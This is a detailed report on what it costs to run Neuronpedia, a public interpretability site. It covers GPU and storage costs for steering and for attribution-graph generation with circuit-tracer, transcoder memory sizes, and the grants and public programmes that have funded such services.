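| 20% | 0.7 | 6.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 35 | 50 | 8 |

So the same record day could require anywhere from one GPU to 50. In the busiest case, merging requests would cut the monthly bill from about $51,000 to $8,100. Without the peak, a single GPU that merged requests could handle the whole day's calls, even if they were all for steering. An operator who lets visitors wait at busy times can therefore save more than one who buys enough GPUs for the worst hour.

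When calls are spread over many models, a site may need more GPUs than its traffic alone would require. Neuronpedia has 43 models, and visitors can steer the ones for which the site has enabled inference. If 20 of those were always loaded, each on its own server, the site would need at least 20 GPUs even on a day without visitors. If 20% of calls used a GPU, about one request would be in progress for every three servers at the record day's peak. Even with an engine 40 times as fast, the site would need the same number of GPUs, because each model would still have to be in memory.

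Faster software can save money on the few models that get heavy traffic. For the rest, it lets visitors do more with hardware the site has to rent anyway. It also makes very large models practical to offer, since visitors could wait minutes for a response from a slow engine. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Neuronpedia now lists, has four times as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B. Its weights are about 156 gigabytes in the compressed form that Helix used, so they would fit on one B300 at $5,760 a month.

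## Generating attribution graphs on request

An attribution graph takes far more computation than an activation test or a steered reply. A single short prompt can require thousands of passes through the model, because the server works backwards from every feature it has to explain. The server also needs transcoders for every layer, which can take up far more memory than the model.

Neuronpedia's graph server uses circuit-tracer, an open-source library by Hanna and Piotrowski. The paper *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how the library applies Anthropic's method to open models.

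### From a prompt to a graph

The server first runs the prompt through the model and passes each layer's MLP input through a transcoder to find the active features. *Circuit Tracing* reports around a hundred per token. These features are the main nodes of the graph, which also has nodes for the prompt's tokens and the most likely next tokens. By default, circuit-tracer includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability. Transcoders reproduce the MLP blocks imperfectly, so the graph also has an error node for each layer and token, representing the part of the MLP output that the features don't account for.

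Next, the server freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the first run. The attention patterns determine how much each token draws on the others, and the normalisation factors rescale the activations. With transcoders replacing the MLP blocks, each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and the server can compute every contribution exactly. The drawback is that the graph shows which information moved between tokens but not why the attention heads moved it.

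The expensive step is the backward pass. For a target feature $t$, the server starts from the direction that the feature reads and carries it back through the frozen model to every earlier layer and token. The influence of an earlier feature $s$ on $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature, $W_{dec,s}$ contains the directions it writes, $W_{enc,t}$ is the direction the target reads, and $J$ describes how the frozen model carries information between the two places. An ordinary transcoder writes to only one layer, so its sum has a single term.

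One backward pass gives the influence of every earlier node on one target, which fills one row of a matrix. The server repeats this for each chosen feature and each likely next token. Some earlier methods switched off one active feature at a time and reran the model. They also needed one pass per feature, but they measured only the feature's effect on the model's output, so finding the connections between features took further work.

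Most of the influences in the finished matrix are tiny, and a graph that displayed them all would be unreadable. To decide which nodes matter, the server ignores the signs and rescales each row to add up to one. It then adds up the influence that travels along paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $A$ is the rescaled matrix and $I$ is the identity matrix. The server keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the connections that account for about 98% of the influence in the reduced graph. According to *Circuit Tracing*, this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the connections. Pruning saves storage and the reader's time but no backward passes, because the server has already run them by then.

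### How the cost grows with the prompt

For a prompt of $T$ tokens, with $k$ active features per token, $L$ layers and $o$ possible next tokens, the number of nodes before pruning is

$$N = T(k + L + 1) + o$$

The number of features therefore grows in proportion to prompt length. The matrix grows with the square of the length, because doubling the length doubles both the number of targets and the number of possible influences on each. Computing time also grows roughly with the square, because a prompt twice as long needs twice as many backward passes, and each covers twice as many tokens.

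The backward passes take less computation than ordinary ones. They skip the MLP blocks, which contain most of a layer's parameters, and because the attention patterns are frozen, they use only half of the matrices in the attention heads. In Gemma 2 2B, the matrices they use contain about 184 million of the model's 2.6 billion parameters. The following estimates for that model count only multiplications by those matrices and assume 100 active features per token, four bytes per matrix entry and 100 trillion operations per second.

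| | 10 tokens | 64 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features | 1,000 | 6,400 | 100,000 |
| All nodes | 1,280 | 8,138 | 127,010 |
| Backward passes | 1,010 | 6,410 | 100,010 |
| Size of the matrix | 5 MB | 209 MB | 51 GB |
| Time for the backward passes | 0.04 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 6 minutes |

A real server is slower, because such small operations don't keep a GPU fully busy and because the server also has to find the features, prune the graph and write the file. The estimates are still compatible with the wait of a few seconds that Lin reported in June 2025. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, about a page and a half of text, the matrix alone would take up more memory than most of the GPUs priced earlier have.

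The server limits this growth by capping the number of features it explains. The default cap in Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* library is 7,500 features, according to its PyPI page, and the sample request in Neuronpedia's instructions for its graph server sets the cap at 5,000. With 5,000 features, the 1,000-token prompt would need 5,010 backward passes, about 18 seconds of arithmetic and a matrix of 2.5 gigabytes. The matrix and the time then grow only in proportion to the length of the prompt.

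The limit makes graphs of longer prompts less complete. At 100 features per token, 5,000 features cover everything in a 50-token prompt but only a twentieth of a 1,000-token one, so it matters which features the server explains. Anthropic's researchers sometimes build a graph outwards from the output, always explaining the most influential remaining features next. The connections they leave out therefore tend to be ones that pruning would have removed anyway.

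The server can also run backward passes in batches. The library's default batch size is 256, while Neuronpedia's sample request uses 48, so 5,010 passes take 105 batches instead of 20. Smaller batches need less GPU memory but make the whole request take longer, so an operator can use a cheaper card if visitors will wait a little longer.

### Why transcoders can outweigh the model

A set of ordinary transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features per layer, takes up 3.9 gigabytes at two bytes per number, compared with 5.2 gigabytes for the model.

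Cross-layer transcoders are much larger because of their extra decoder matrices, 351 for Gemma 2 2B instead of 26. Hanna and Piotrowski released a CLT for this model with 2.5 million features. Neuronpedia's *8-CLT-HP*, the site's page for one of its layers, lists 98,000 features, which agrees with the total divided by 26. The exact number is 98,304, so the decoders contain

$$\frac{26 \times 27}{2} \times 98{,}304 \times 2{,}304 \approx 79.5 \text{ billion parameters}$$

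At 16 bits each, these take up 159 gigabytes, a figure calculated from the dimensions rather than measured from the files. Storing them at 32 bits would double it. The encoders add another 12 gigabytes.

| Transcoders for Gemma 2 2B | Encoders | Decoders | Total | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per layer, 16,384 features each | 2.0 GB | 2.0 GB | 3.9 GB | 0.8 times |
| Cross-layer, 16,384 per layer | 2.0 GB | 26.5 GB | 28.5 GB | 5 times |
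| Cross-layer, 98,304 per layer | 11.8 GB | 159 GB | 171 GB | 33 times |

A formula in *CLT-Forge* gives a similar result. For $L$ layers, activations of size $d$ and $e$ times as many features as activations in each layer,

$$N_{CLT} = \left(\frac{L(L-1)}{2} + L\right) e\,d^2$$

This counts decoders only for layers after the feature's own. For the Gemma CLT, it gives 79.5 billion parameters for encoders and decoders together, 7% below the total in the table. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model with 16 layers, and with 48 features per activation in each layer, it gives 27.4 billion parameters, over 20 times the size of the model.

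Cross-layer transcoders quickly become impractical for large models because the number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and would need 1,953 decoder matrices. Even at a modest 16,384 features per layer, these would take up 344 gigabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for the decoders of ordinary transcoders. McDougall and colleagues trained ordinary transcoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3 but cross-layer ones only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

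Somebody also has to train the transcoders before a site can offer graphs. *Circuit Tracing* estimates that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,844 hours. At Runpod's August 2026 price, those runs would cost about $600 and $11,100. Storing the activations used for training can cost more than the GPUs. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint post by five research groups from August 2025, reports that saving a billion tokens of activations from every layer of Llama 1B takes over 130 terabytes, which would cost about $3,000 a month at Amazon's list price. EleutherAI's training library avoids this storage by computing activations during training.

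The argument for cross-layer transcoders, despite the cost of their many decoders, is that they make better graphs. With ordinary transcoders, nearly the same feature often appears in several layers in a row, and each copy becomes a node that the server has to explain and the reader has to interpret. A single cross-layer feature can replace the whole chain, so the graph needs fewer nodes and fewer backward passes. In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally did better even when both kinds had the same number of parameters. But they found ordinary transcoders "not dramatically worse", which makes them a reasonable choice for a free website. Neuronpedia's first graphs used ordinary transcoders from Gemma Scope.

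### Reading the decoders from disk

Keeping the whole 2.5-million-feature CLT in GPU memory alongside Gemma 2 2B would take about 176 gigabytes, not counting working space. That would require a B300, which costs $5,760 a month, compared with $197 for a card that can hold Gemma 2 2B alone.

Circuit-tracer avoids this by leaving the decoders on disk. For each prompt, the server needs only the decoder directions of the active features. A ten-token prompt with 1,000 active features needs about 62 megabytes of the 159 gigabytes, or 0.04%, and a 64-token prompt needs about 400 megabytes. The library stores the weights in a file format that lets it read selected parts without loading the whole file.

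At two gigabytes per second, reading 62 megabytes takes 0.03 seconds, while reading all the decoders would take 80 seconds. The actual wait is longer because the 62 megabytes are scattered through the files, and a disk reads scattered data more slowly. Even so, the operator saves most of the cost of a large GPU by accepting a short delay and paying perhaps $12 a month for disk space at Runpod's price.

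The encoders are harder to leave on disk because the server needs all of them for every prompt. It has to multiply the activations by every encoder to find which features are active. It can keep the encoders in GPU memory, which raises the total for the 2.5-million-feature CLT to 17 gigabytes, or load them one layer at a time. Loading them by layer takes less than half a gigabyte at once, but the server then has to read 12 gigabytes for every graph, which takes about six seconds. A machine with plenty of ordinary memory can keep the files there after the first graph and shorten the wait for later ones.

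Version 0.2 of the library introduced both options for cross-layer transcoders in August 2025, according to Decode Research's release notes, *Releases*. The notes recommend using the disk for decoders in general, but for encoders only when memory is short. Both options require files in the library's own format, so the developers at first uploaded second copies of other people's transcoders, including all of those in Gemma Scope 2. They found that this wasted time and space, and since January 2026 users have been able to convert the files on their own machines instead.

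Loading from disk also introduced a bug on machines with several GPUs. Xwwan (2025) reported in *Fix*, a correction to the library's code, that weights loaded this way went to the first GPU even when the user had chosen the second, which stopped the program with an error. An operator trying to run one graph server on each GPU of a shared machine would have had this problem. The developers accepted the correction in January 2026.

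### Which models and prompts fit

Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 gigabytes of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. An A40 GPU, which has 48 gigabytes and costs $321 a month, is enough for either. They tested the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source tools for finding circuits had only been used on models of up to 2 billion.

Users can make graphs for the smallest supported models without renting hardware. Google Colab, a service for running code in a web browser, provides free T4 GPUs with 15 gigabytes of memory. In 2025, Gemma 2 2B was the only model the developers offered there, because the free machines have only 12.7 gigabytes of system RAM. Making graphs this way puts no load on Neuronpedia's servers, but users have to run a Python notebook.

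The library required each model to fit on a single GPU, which made large models disproportionately expensive to graph. An operator could steer Llama 3.3 70B on four A40s for $1,285 a month, but generating graphs for it would have required a B300 at $5,760. The model would also need transcoders for all 80 layers.

By version 0.5, in April 2026, the list of supported models had grown to include Gemma 3 27B and a cross-layer transcoder for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Gemma 3 works only with a second version of the software, built on nnsight. The PyPI page describes this version as slower, less memory-efficient and still experimental. The page's example for Gemma 3 27B uses transcoders with 262,000 features per layer. Their encoders alone take up about 175 gigabytes at two bytes per number. If a server read them from disk for every prompt, the reading would take almost a minute and a half each time.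 Transcoders with 16,384 features per layer would reduce this to about five seconds.

An attribution graph is useful only if the reader also has activation examples that show what each node means. When Decode Research added support for Gemma Scope 2 in January 2026, users could view graphs only for the 270-million-parameter models and some of the 1-billion-parameter ones, because the example files for the others weren't ready. Example files are fairly small. The user mntss, in *gemma-scope-transcoders*, published examples for Gemma 2 2B in files of about 130 to 170 megabytes per layer, or 8 to 10 kilobytes per feature. That is about a seventh of Neuronpedia's average per feature, but producing the files still requires searching a corpus, as every dashboard does.

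Prompt length was the tighter limit on the website. Neuronpedia capped prompts at 64 tokens when it added Qwen3-4B in August 2025, according to *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025). Lin expected to raise the cap after adding and testing the memory savings from version 0.2 of circuit-tracer. The Anthropic Fellows program supplied the model's transcoders, so Neuronpedia lacked only server capacity.

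Sixty-four tokens is enough for a question such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, but Qwen3-4B often writes hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Lin suggested that users compare this written reasoning with what happens inside the model. The 64-token limit allowed this only for the first few sentences, or for a shortened version that users pasted in themselves.

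Graphs for long prompts are also hard to read, so more memory would not solve the whole problem. Lin added horizontal scrolling for prompts of more than 16 tokens because the nodes had become too crowded to select, and expected longer prompts to need several more changes. Lindsey and colleagues list graphs for thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens as an open research question, and don't know whether such a graph would depend on a few important tokens or on many. If only a few matter, a server could graph only those, and long prompts would cost much less than the square law implies.

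### Attention nodes and the April 2026 update

Freezing the attention patterns keeps the arithmetic simple, but the resulting graphs don't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues added a kind of graph that partly explains this, based on work by the research group OpenMOSS. These graphs add LORSA (low-rank sparse attention) nodes, which represent what the attention heads do, as transcoder features do for the MLP blocks. When a visitor selects a LORSA node, the site lists the pairs of features that caused the model to attend from one token to another.

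The new graphs cost more to support. The operator has to load two sets of features instead of one, and building dashboards for the second set requires another corpus search and another round of labeling. More nodes also require more backward passes, and a list of feature pairs can grow with the square of the number of features. Neuronpedia offered the new graphs for one model, Qwen3-1.7B, which is smaller than the two models it already supported for ordinary graphs.

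The same update made circuit-tracer compatible with TopK transcoders, including a set that researchers at Meta had trained for Llama 3 8B. It also let researchers display features stored on their own computers. Previously they had to upload the example files for a new set of transcoders to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, before they could view a graph that used them. As of November 2026, Neuronpedia's menu still listed April as the date of the graph tool's latest update, although the tool has since switched to interp-engine for its computation.

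### Storing, sharing and uploading graphs

A finished graph is a text file that lists the nodes and connections left after pruning. If each connection takes about 100 bytes, the 2-megabyte file for the prompt "1 2 " holds at most 20,000 connections, and a 100-megabyte file holds up to a million. The smaller figure is consistent with *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a typical pruned graph as having hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

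Neuronpedia's sample request keeps the connections that account for 85% of the influence, instead of the library's default of 98%. The heavier pruning makes the file smaller and the graph easier to read, but it leaves out some weaker connections.

The web application sends the graph server the prompt and a signed URL, which permits an upload to one location in the site's S3 storage. The server uploads the graph file directly to that location, compressing it first if the request specifies compression.

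Sending a large graph to users can cost more than computing it. At Amazon's list price, each download of an uncompressed 100-megabyte file costs 0.9 cents, while three seconds on an A5000 cost about 0.02 cents. A thousand downloads of that graph would cost $9, compared with 18 cents for a 2-megabyte graph. Storing 7,000 graphs of 100 megabytes each would cost only about $16 a month.

Saved graphs can also contain mistakes that have since been fixed. In January 2026, Decode Research corrected a mistake that had exaggerated the error nodes, and the connections from them, in some graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3. The correction applied only to new graphs, so anyone who had saved an affected graph had to generate it again.

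Visitors to Neuronpedia generated almost 5,000 graphs in the first weeks, according to Lin's post of 13 June 2025. By early August the total had passed 7,000, which suggests that use had settled at around 40 graphs a day. At that rate, an A5000 that was always on would cost about 16 cents per graph, and a server that started on request would cost about 0.3 cents (both are estimates, based on the loading time given earlier for Gemma 2 2B). Starting the server on request therefore suits this tool well, and Neuronpedia has code for doing so on Runpod Serverless. Users already expect to wait a few seconds for a graph, and will probably spend much longer reading it.

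Uploads cost the site even less. Neuronpedia accepts graphs computed elsewhere with any software, model or transcoders, and visitors can explore and annotate them like the site's own. A validator on the site checks a file's structure and reports missing fields. Researchers at Goodfire uploaded a graph of GPT-2 Small, and researchers at EleutherAI uploaded one of a four-layer research model. The site also displays Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public.

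When researchers upload a graph, they pay for the GPU and Neuronpedia pays only for storage and traffic. The site can therefore show graphs of models that it couldn't afford to keep loaded or has no permission to run. But visitors can't enter a new prompt for such a model, or test an explanation by switching off a feature and seeing whether the answer changes. Both require a server with the model and its transcoders loaded.

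## Who has paid for free public access

Charitable donors pay for most of what visitors run on Neuronpedia, starting with a few thousand dollars in 2023. Governments, universities and companies have paid for comparable services, with different rules about who may use them and for how long.

### The first grants

Lin built a working version of the site, then still a game, before he asked anyone for money. In 2023 he posted it on Manifund, where regrantors each have a budget to give away as they see fit. One of them, Austin Chen, gave Lin $2,500 for the work he had already done. Chen guessed that three or four weeks of engineering of that quality would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. The transaction list on Lin's Manifund profile shows no other donation.

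Lin also received a grant of about $25,000 that year from EV, apparently Effective Ventures. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which gives small grants for work on AI safety and on reducing other risks to humanity's future, was legally part of this charity.

Both grants had run out by 9 February 2024, and Lin was paying the bills himself. A few days earlier, he had applied to the LTFF and to a grant programme run by OpenAI's Superalignment team. The LTFF agreed to fund him for one year, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*. In his Manifund update, Lin mentions the grant but not its size.

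Judging by its other grants, the LTFF probably gave Lin less than the $250,000 he was seeking on Manifund. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund paid out $5.4 million to 141 grantees in those 11 months, an average of $38,000. A $250,000 grant would have been almost 5% of that total. Two one-year grants described in the report, for people who maintain websites or make videos about AI safety, came to about $99,000 and $122,000.

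### The $250,000 budget

Lin's request on Manifund contains the only detailed budget for the site. It lists one annual cost and three monthly costs. The last column shows the monthly costs as yearly amounts.

| Item | As Lin listed it | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, state and local taxes | $90,000 a year | $90,000 |
| Inference servers, databases and similar | $3,000–5,000 a month | $36,000–60,000 |
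| Contractors, perhaps an intern | $3,000 a month | $36,000 |
| Lin's rent, insurance and other living costs | $5,000–7,000 a month | $60,000–84,000 |
| Total | $250,000 | $222,000–270,000 |

Lin gave the period as February 2023 to February 2024, but he almost certainly meant February 2024 to February 2025. He wrote the request after his earlier money had run out in February 2024, and he set milestones for July and October.

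Servers and databases account for 14% to 24% of the $250,000. Most of the rest would have supported one person, Lin, and paid his taxes. Tax is the largest item because the money would have gone to Lin as personal income, and he warned that the tax could be higher if he were paid as a contractor.

The computing costs were low because the site was small. It held about 294,000 features from GPT-2 Small and ran its live tests on CPUs. At the prices given earlier, even the upper figure of $5,000 a month would not cover renting one B300, which is enough to hold Llama 3.3 70B.

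Lin called $250,000 close to the minimum for keeping the site running, and $500,000 ideal. The extra money would mainly have paid for other people's time. He was doing all the programming, design, support and fundraising himself, and working more than 70 hours a week.

### Who supports the site now

Decode Research now runs Neuronpedia, and a charity called Ashgro is its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor accepts and manages donations for a project that has no charitable status of its own, usually for a percentage. In late November 2026, Neuronpedia listed its supporters as Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the LTFF, AISTOF (the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund), Anthropic, Manifund "and others".

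According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and opened its funds to more donors, after years of relying mainly on the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. An editor's note on Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for grant applicants, confirms the name change.

The largest grant with a known amount is the $133,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn to Decode Research in its 2024 round. The fund, which organises the assessment of applications for a few wealthy donors, isn't on the current list of funders. The money was for general support, so Decode Research could spend it on salaries, servers or anything else it needed for the work.

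| When | Source | Stated amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Austin Chen, through Manifund | $2,500 | Work already done |
| 2023 | EV | About $25,000 | Early development |
| 2024 | LTFF | None | One year of Neuronpedia |
| 2024 round | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $133,000 | General support |
| After Gemma Scope's release | Targeted grant through Manifund | None | Dashboards and labels |
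| By November 2026 | Open Philanthropy, AISTOF, Anthropic | None | Not stated |

The stated amounts add up to about $160,500, which would cover less than eight months of Lin's 2024 budget. The site has been running for more than three years and has grown far beyond that budget, so most of its money must have come from grants whose size isn't public. It is also unclear how much of the support was cash, since a list of supporters could include companies that gave computing time or their employees' work.

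Neuronpedia does not appear to have any public budget or accounts more recent than Lin's request. Ashgro's tax returns don't show its finances separately, because a sponsor reports on all its projects together. Small donations probably contribute little, since Decode's fundraising page on Every.org shows only one donor, David Chanin, who has also trained many of the SAEs on Neuronpedia.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has not recommended a second grant to Decode Research, which is missing from the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and from its 2026 list. Money was not scarce, since the fund expected to distribute about $35 million in the 2025 round and $64 million in the main 2026 round. Decode Research may not have applied.

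### Grants for a single task

The targeted grant in the table was for computing the Gemma Scope dashboards and labels. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that trained those SAEs, suggested that Decode Research apply through Manifund and expected to fund at least part of the grant. The two sides had agreed on the amount beforehand. Lin gave few details about the work in the first version of the application, partly because he was unsure what Google DeepMind would want him to disclose. He added details and links after Chen asked for more openness.

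Google therefore paid to train the features, and at least part of the money to make them browsable came through a charitable funding site. Lin wrote that none of the project's other funds had been set aside for the task. Whether Google contributed computing or money in some other way isn't public.

A grant like this leaves the operator with a new, continuing storage cost. At Neuronpedia's average dashboard size, 40 million dashboards take up about 2.7 terabytes. Keeping them in both the database and the export files would cost roughly $370 a month, or $4,400 a year, at the storage prices assumed earlier. The grant didn't cover storage, so the operator has to pay for it from general funds such as Tallinn's.

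### Public research money in the United States

Users of the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the shared service that keeps large models loaded for researchers, write their experiments in Python with the nnsight library and send them to NDIF's servers. NDIF has no collection of feature pages.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds free public access through a $9 million grant, announced by Northeastern University (2024), with the computer scientist David Bau as lead investigator. The grant is 36 times Lin's annual budget, but it covers several years and pays for developing new software as well as running a service.

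NSF releases the money in stages. According to HigherGov, a website that tracks US government awards, the amount formally committed has risen from $1.6 million to $6.2 million. If the total is still $9 million, about $2.8 million remains to be committed.

The grant is also only part of what the public pays. NDIF says its computing capacity comes from Delta, a supercomputing project at the University of Illinois that NSF funds separately. *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, published by NCSA, which runs the machines, describes plans to use DeltaAI, a newer system that is also part of NSF's computing programme. A website that rents GPUs from a company has to pay for them from its own budget.

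Public funding influences who the service is for. NSF described the goal as giving US researchers access to advanced models and their internal computations. NDIF builds its user community with a network of 63 universities and colleges. Neuronpedia's visitors don't need a university affiliation or programming skills, but they can run only the experiments its tools support.

When the grant ends, Northeastern University will have to either find new money to keep models loaded or offer a smaller service. People can still use the software after that, because nnsight and NDIF's server code are public. Neuronpedia, for example, relied on nnsight for several models before it had its own engine.

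Private donors also support research related to NDIF. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,095,017 over two years for Bau's research group to work on interpreting language models. The grant announcement doesn't mention NDIF.

### A European pilot on eight GPUs

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to set up a similar service in Europe. Students on a master's programme at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany installed NDIF's software on a server with eight A6000 GPUs, each with 48 gigabytes of memory. They offered free access from 12 May to 25 June 2025. Twenty-nine researchers applied, and the students chose 16 from seven countries, partly based on whether the server could handle the proposed experiments.

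Three models filled the machine's eight GPUs. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama used five, an 8-billion-parameter version used two, and GPT-2 Small used one. GPT-2 Small's weights need about a quarter of a gigabyte, but the software couldn't share a GPU between models, so the rest of that GPU's memory went unused. A feature site that hosted many small models this way would waste most of its budget.

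Use grew slowly, then passed 700 requests in one day near the end. Renting eight A40s, which have the same amount of memory, would cost about $2,600 a month at the prices given earlier. That would have been about 12 cents per request on the busiest day and many times more on the quiet days in May.

The researchers who gave feedback liked the service, and all of them wanted access to continue. Some also asked for pages like Neuronpedia's. Half of the respondents estimated that the service saved them 10% to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30% to 50%, and one person reported more. Those shares fit a group of only six people, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback, so the responses are weak evidence of demand.

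The pilot shows why a university can't simply run such a service on its existing supercomputer. Friedrich-Alexander University lent the team a cluster of eight AMD GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each, without a formal agreement. Like most academic supercomputers, the cluster sets fixed time limits on jobs, but a public service has to keep a model loaded indefinitely. The cluster also didn't allow Docker, the packaging software NDIF relies on, so the team had to rebuild parts of the system. Free computing time is better suited to one-off work, such as the corpus searches behind dashboards.

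After the study, the Ansbach server remained available to selected pilot users, and the participating institutions confirmed long-term support for the infrastructure. The team was negotiating for newer GPUs at Heilbronn University, had applied for money to build tools that need no programming, and was still exploring ways to fund a wider service. Meanwhile, access depended on the goodwill of a few institutions and on a server the university already had.

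### A company service that closed

Goodfire opened an interpretability service called Ember in December 2024 and called it the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability. Neuronpedia had made a similar claim for its own API nine months earlier. Programmers could use Ember to find features in models such as Llama 3.3 70B and use them to steer the models. Goodfire named the Japanese retailer Rakuten and the safety organisation Apollo Research among its users.

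The service lasted little more than a year. In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* that it had deprecated its SAE demonstration and API. API Evangelist's directory entry, *Goodfire*, describes the company as moving its interpretability work into Silico, a platform that also covers biology and robotics.

Goodfire gave no reason in its notice, but a shortage of money is unlikely. The company had announced a $50 million investment in April 2025, 200 times Lin's 2024 budget. Investors expect a company to put its engineers on its most promising products, and a general feature service may not have been one of them.

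People can still use some of Ember's features because Goodfire released the SAEs behind it, as it had promised at the launch. It published SAEs for two Llama models in January 2025, and Neuronpedia added the one for Llama 3.3 70B that November, three months before Goodfire's notice. Anyone can browse that SAE's features on Neuronpedia without a Goodfire account, and Decode Research now pays to host them.

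### What AI companies pay for

Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba have released features or interpretability tools that Neuronpedia displays. The company behind each release usually pays the researchers and the cost of training. Anyone can download the files, and they remain useful even if the company loses interest, as long as somebody stores them. But a web page with examples, a search box and live steering stays online only while someone pays to host it.

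Anthropic's fellows wrote the library for the attribution graph tools, and Decode Research hosted the interface. Anthropic's announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), doesn't mention a payment to Decode Research for the engineering or the GPUs.

This arrangement benefits the companies, which avoid building and maintaining a public website for each project and reach researchers who already use Neuronpedia. Visitors can compare features from competing companies in one place. Decode Research gets material it could not have afforded to produce, but it pays to display it.

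### Moving the cost to users

Lin released Neuronpedia's code in March 2025, which gave users a way to pay for their own computing. The code and data have an MIT licence, according to Decode, so anybody may copy, change or sell them as long as they keep the licence notice. Researchers can load their own features into a private copy on their own hardware or rented servers. A button in Lin's announcement installs a copy of the website with Vercel, a web hosting company, in a few clicks.

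Anyone who runs a private copy of Neuronpedia pays for its database, GPUs and use of outside companies' services. A private copy suits unpublished work and experiments that would exceed the public site's rate limits. It also suits startups, which Lin invited to build on the code, so donors to Neuronpedia are helping companies that may never give anything back.

Moving a cost from donors to users can raise the total. If ten research groups each keep Gemma 2 2B loaded on their own GPU, together they pay about $1,970 a month at the prices given earlier. One shared server at $197 a month could probably handle all their requests. Private copies save donors money, but students without a budget need a shared site.

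Decode Research still pays to store and deliver the public datasets, including new ones that users contribute. It also has to document the code, answer questions and check other people's changes. Lin hoped that researchers would write the technical parts of new tools while his team handled the interface and the scaling, but he expected his team to keep doing most of the work at first because the code was still hard for outsiders to extend.

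Coding agents may shift more of this work to users. Lin had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, build a steering app from Neuronpedia's components with a single prompt and no corrections. Somebody still has to pay for the server that runs the app's model.

Charging visitors would be a more direct way to share the cost. In 2023, a player of the original game asked Lin for a subscription, and he replied, "if only!" Covering the 2024 budget would take more than 1,000 subscribers at $20 a month. Interpretability is a small field and many newcomers are students, so a fee high enough to matter would probably drive away the people who benefit most from a free site. Lin's stated aim was "free, open, and frictionless hosting for all interpretability researchers".

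### Relying on a few funders

Some of the supporters Neuronpedia lists share donors. Besides his grant to Decode Research, Tallinn gave $692,000 to the LTFF in the second half of 2023 and $90,000 to Manifund in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF two dollars for each dollar from other donors, up to a limit that the fund reached. Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, joined Tallinn in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. If either man changed his priorities, several of Neuronpedia's possible funding sources could shrink at once.

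LTFF grants can become harder to get when the fund runs short of money or when an applicant's field attracts other funders. Zhang and colleagues write that the fund ran short of cash in 2023 and became more selective, especially around September. It recovered, but also raised its standard for grants in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work inside, because its managers thought the field now had enough other funders and employers. They called the change mild or moderate and remained optimistic about the research.

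Relying on a few donors has advantages for a young project. Chen could judge the website himself and give $2,500 without a long application. He later called it one of his "most prescient" grants. The LTFF supported Lin as he turned the game into a research tool, when he had no institutional backing and little evidence that researchers would use it. A government programme on the scale of NDIF would not have suited one engineer with a prototype.

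If the site lost its funding, part of it could stay open. GPUs for live tests and steering are the easiest large expense to cut. Without them, visitors could not try anything new, but the stored pages would still work. By the earlier estimates, the database and export files cost about $16,000 a year, so a grant the size of Tallinn's could keep the pages online for eight years if nobody had to be paid to maintain them.

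If Decode Research shut down, another group could rebuild the site from the public code and data. It would have to copy the data before Amazon closed the account that holds it. Links in published papers to the site's dashboards would break unless the new group took over the web address. User accounts and private lists might disappear, since the public exports consist of research data.

### Relying on one main engineer

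In early 2024, the site depended entirely on Lin. He listed poor uptime and a lack of useful feedback among the ways it could fail, and said he wanted contractors to take over many of his tasks. Decode Research has since added people. Its application for the dashboard grant names Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges along with Lin, and in May 2025 Anthropic described Tigges as the group's science lead and director, with Lin in charge of Neuronpedia.

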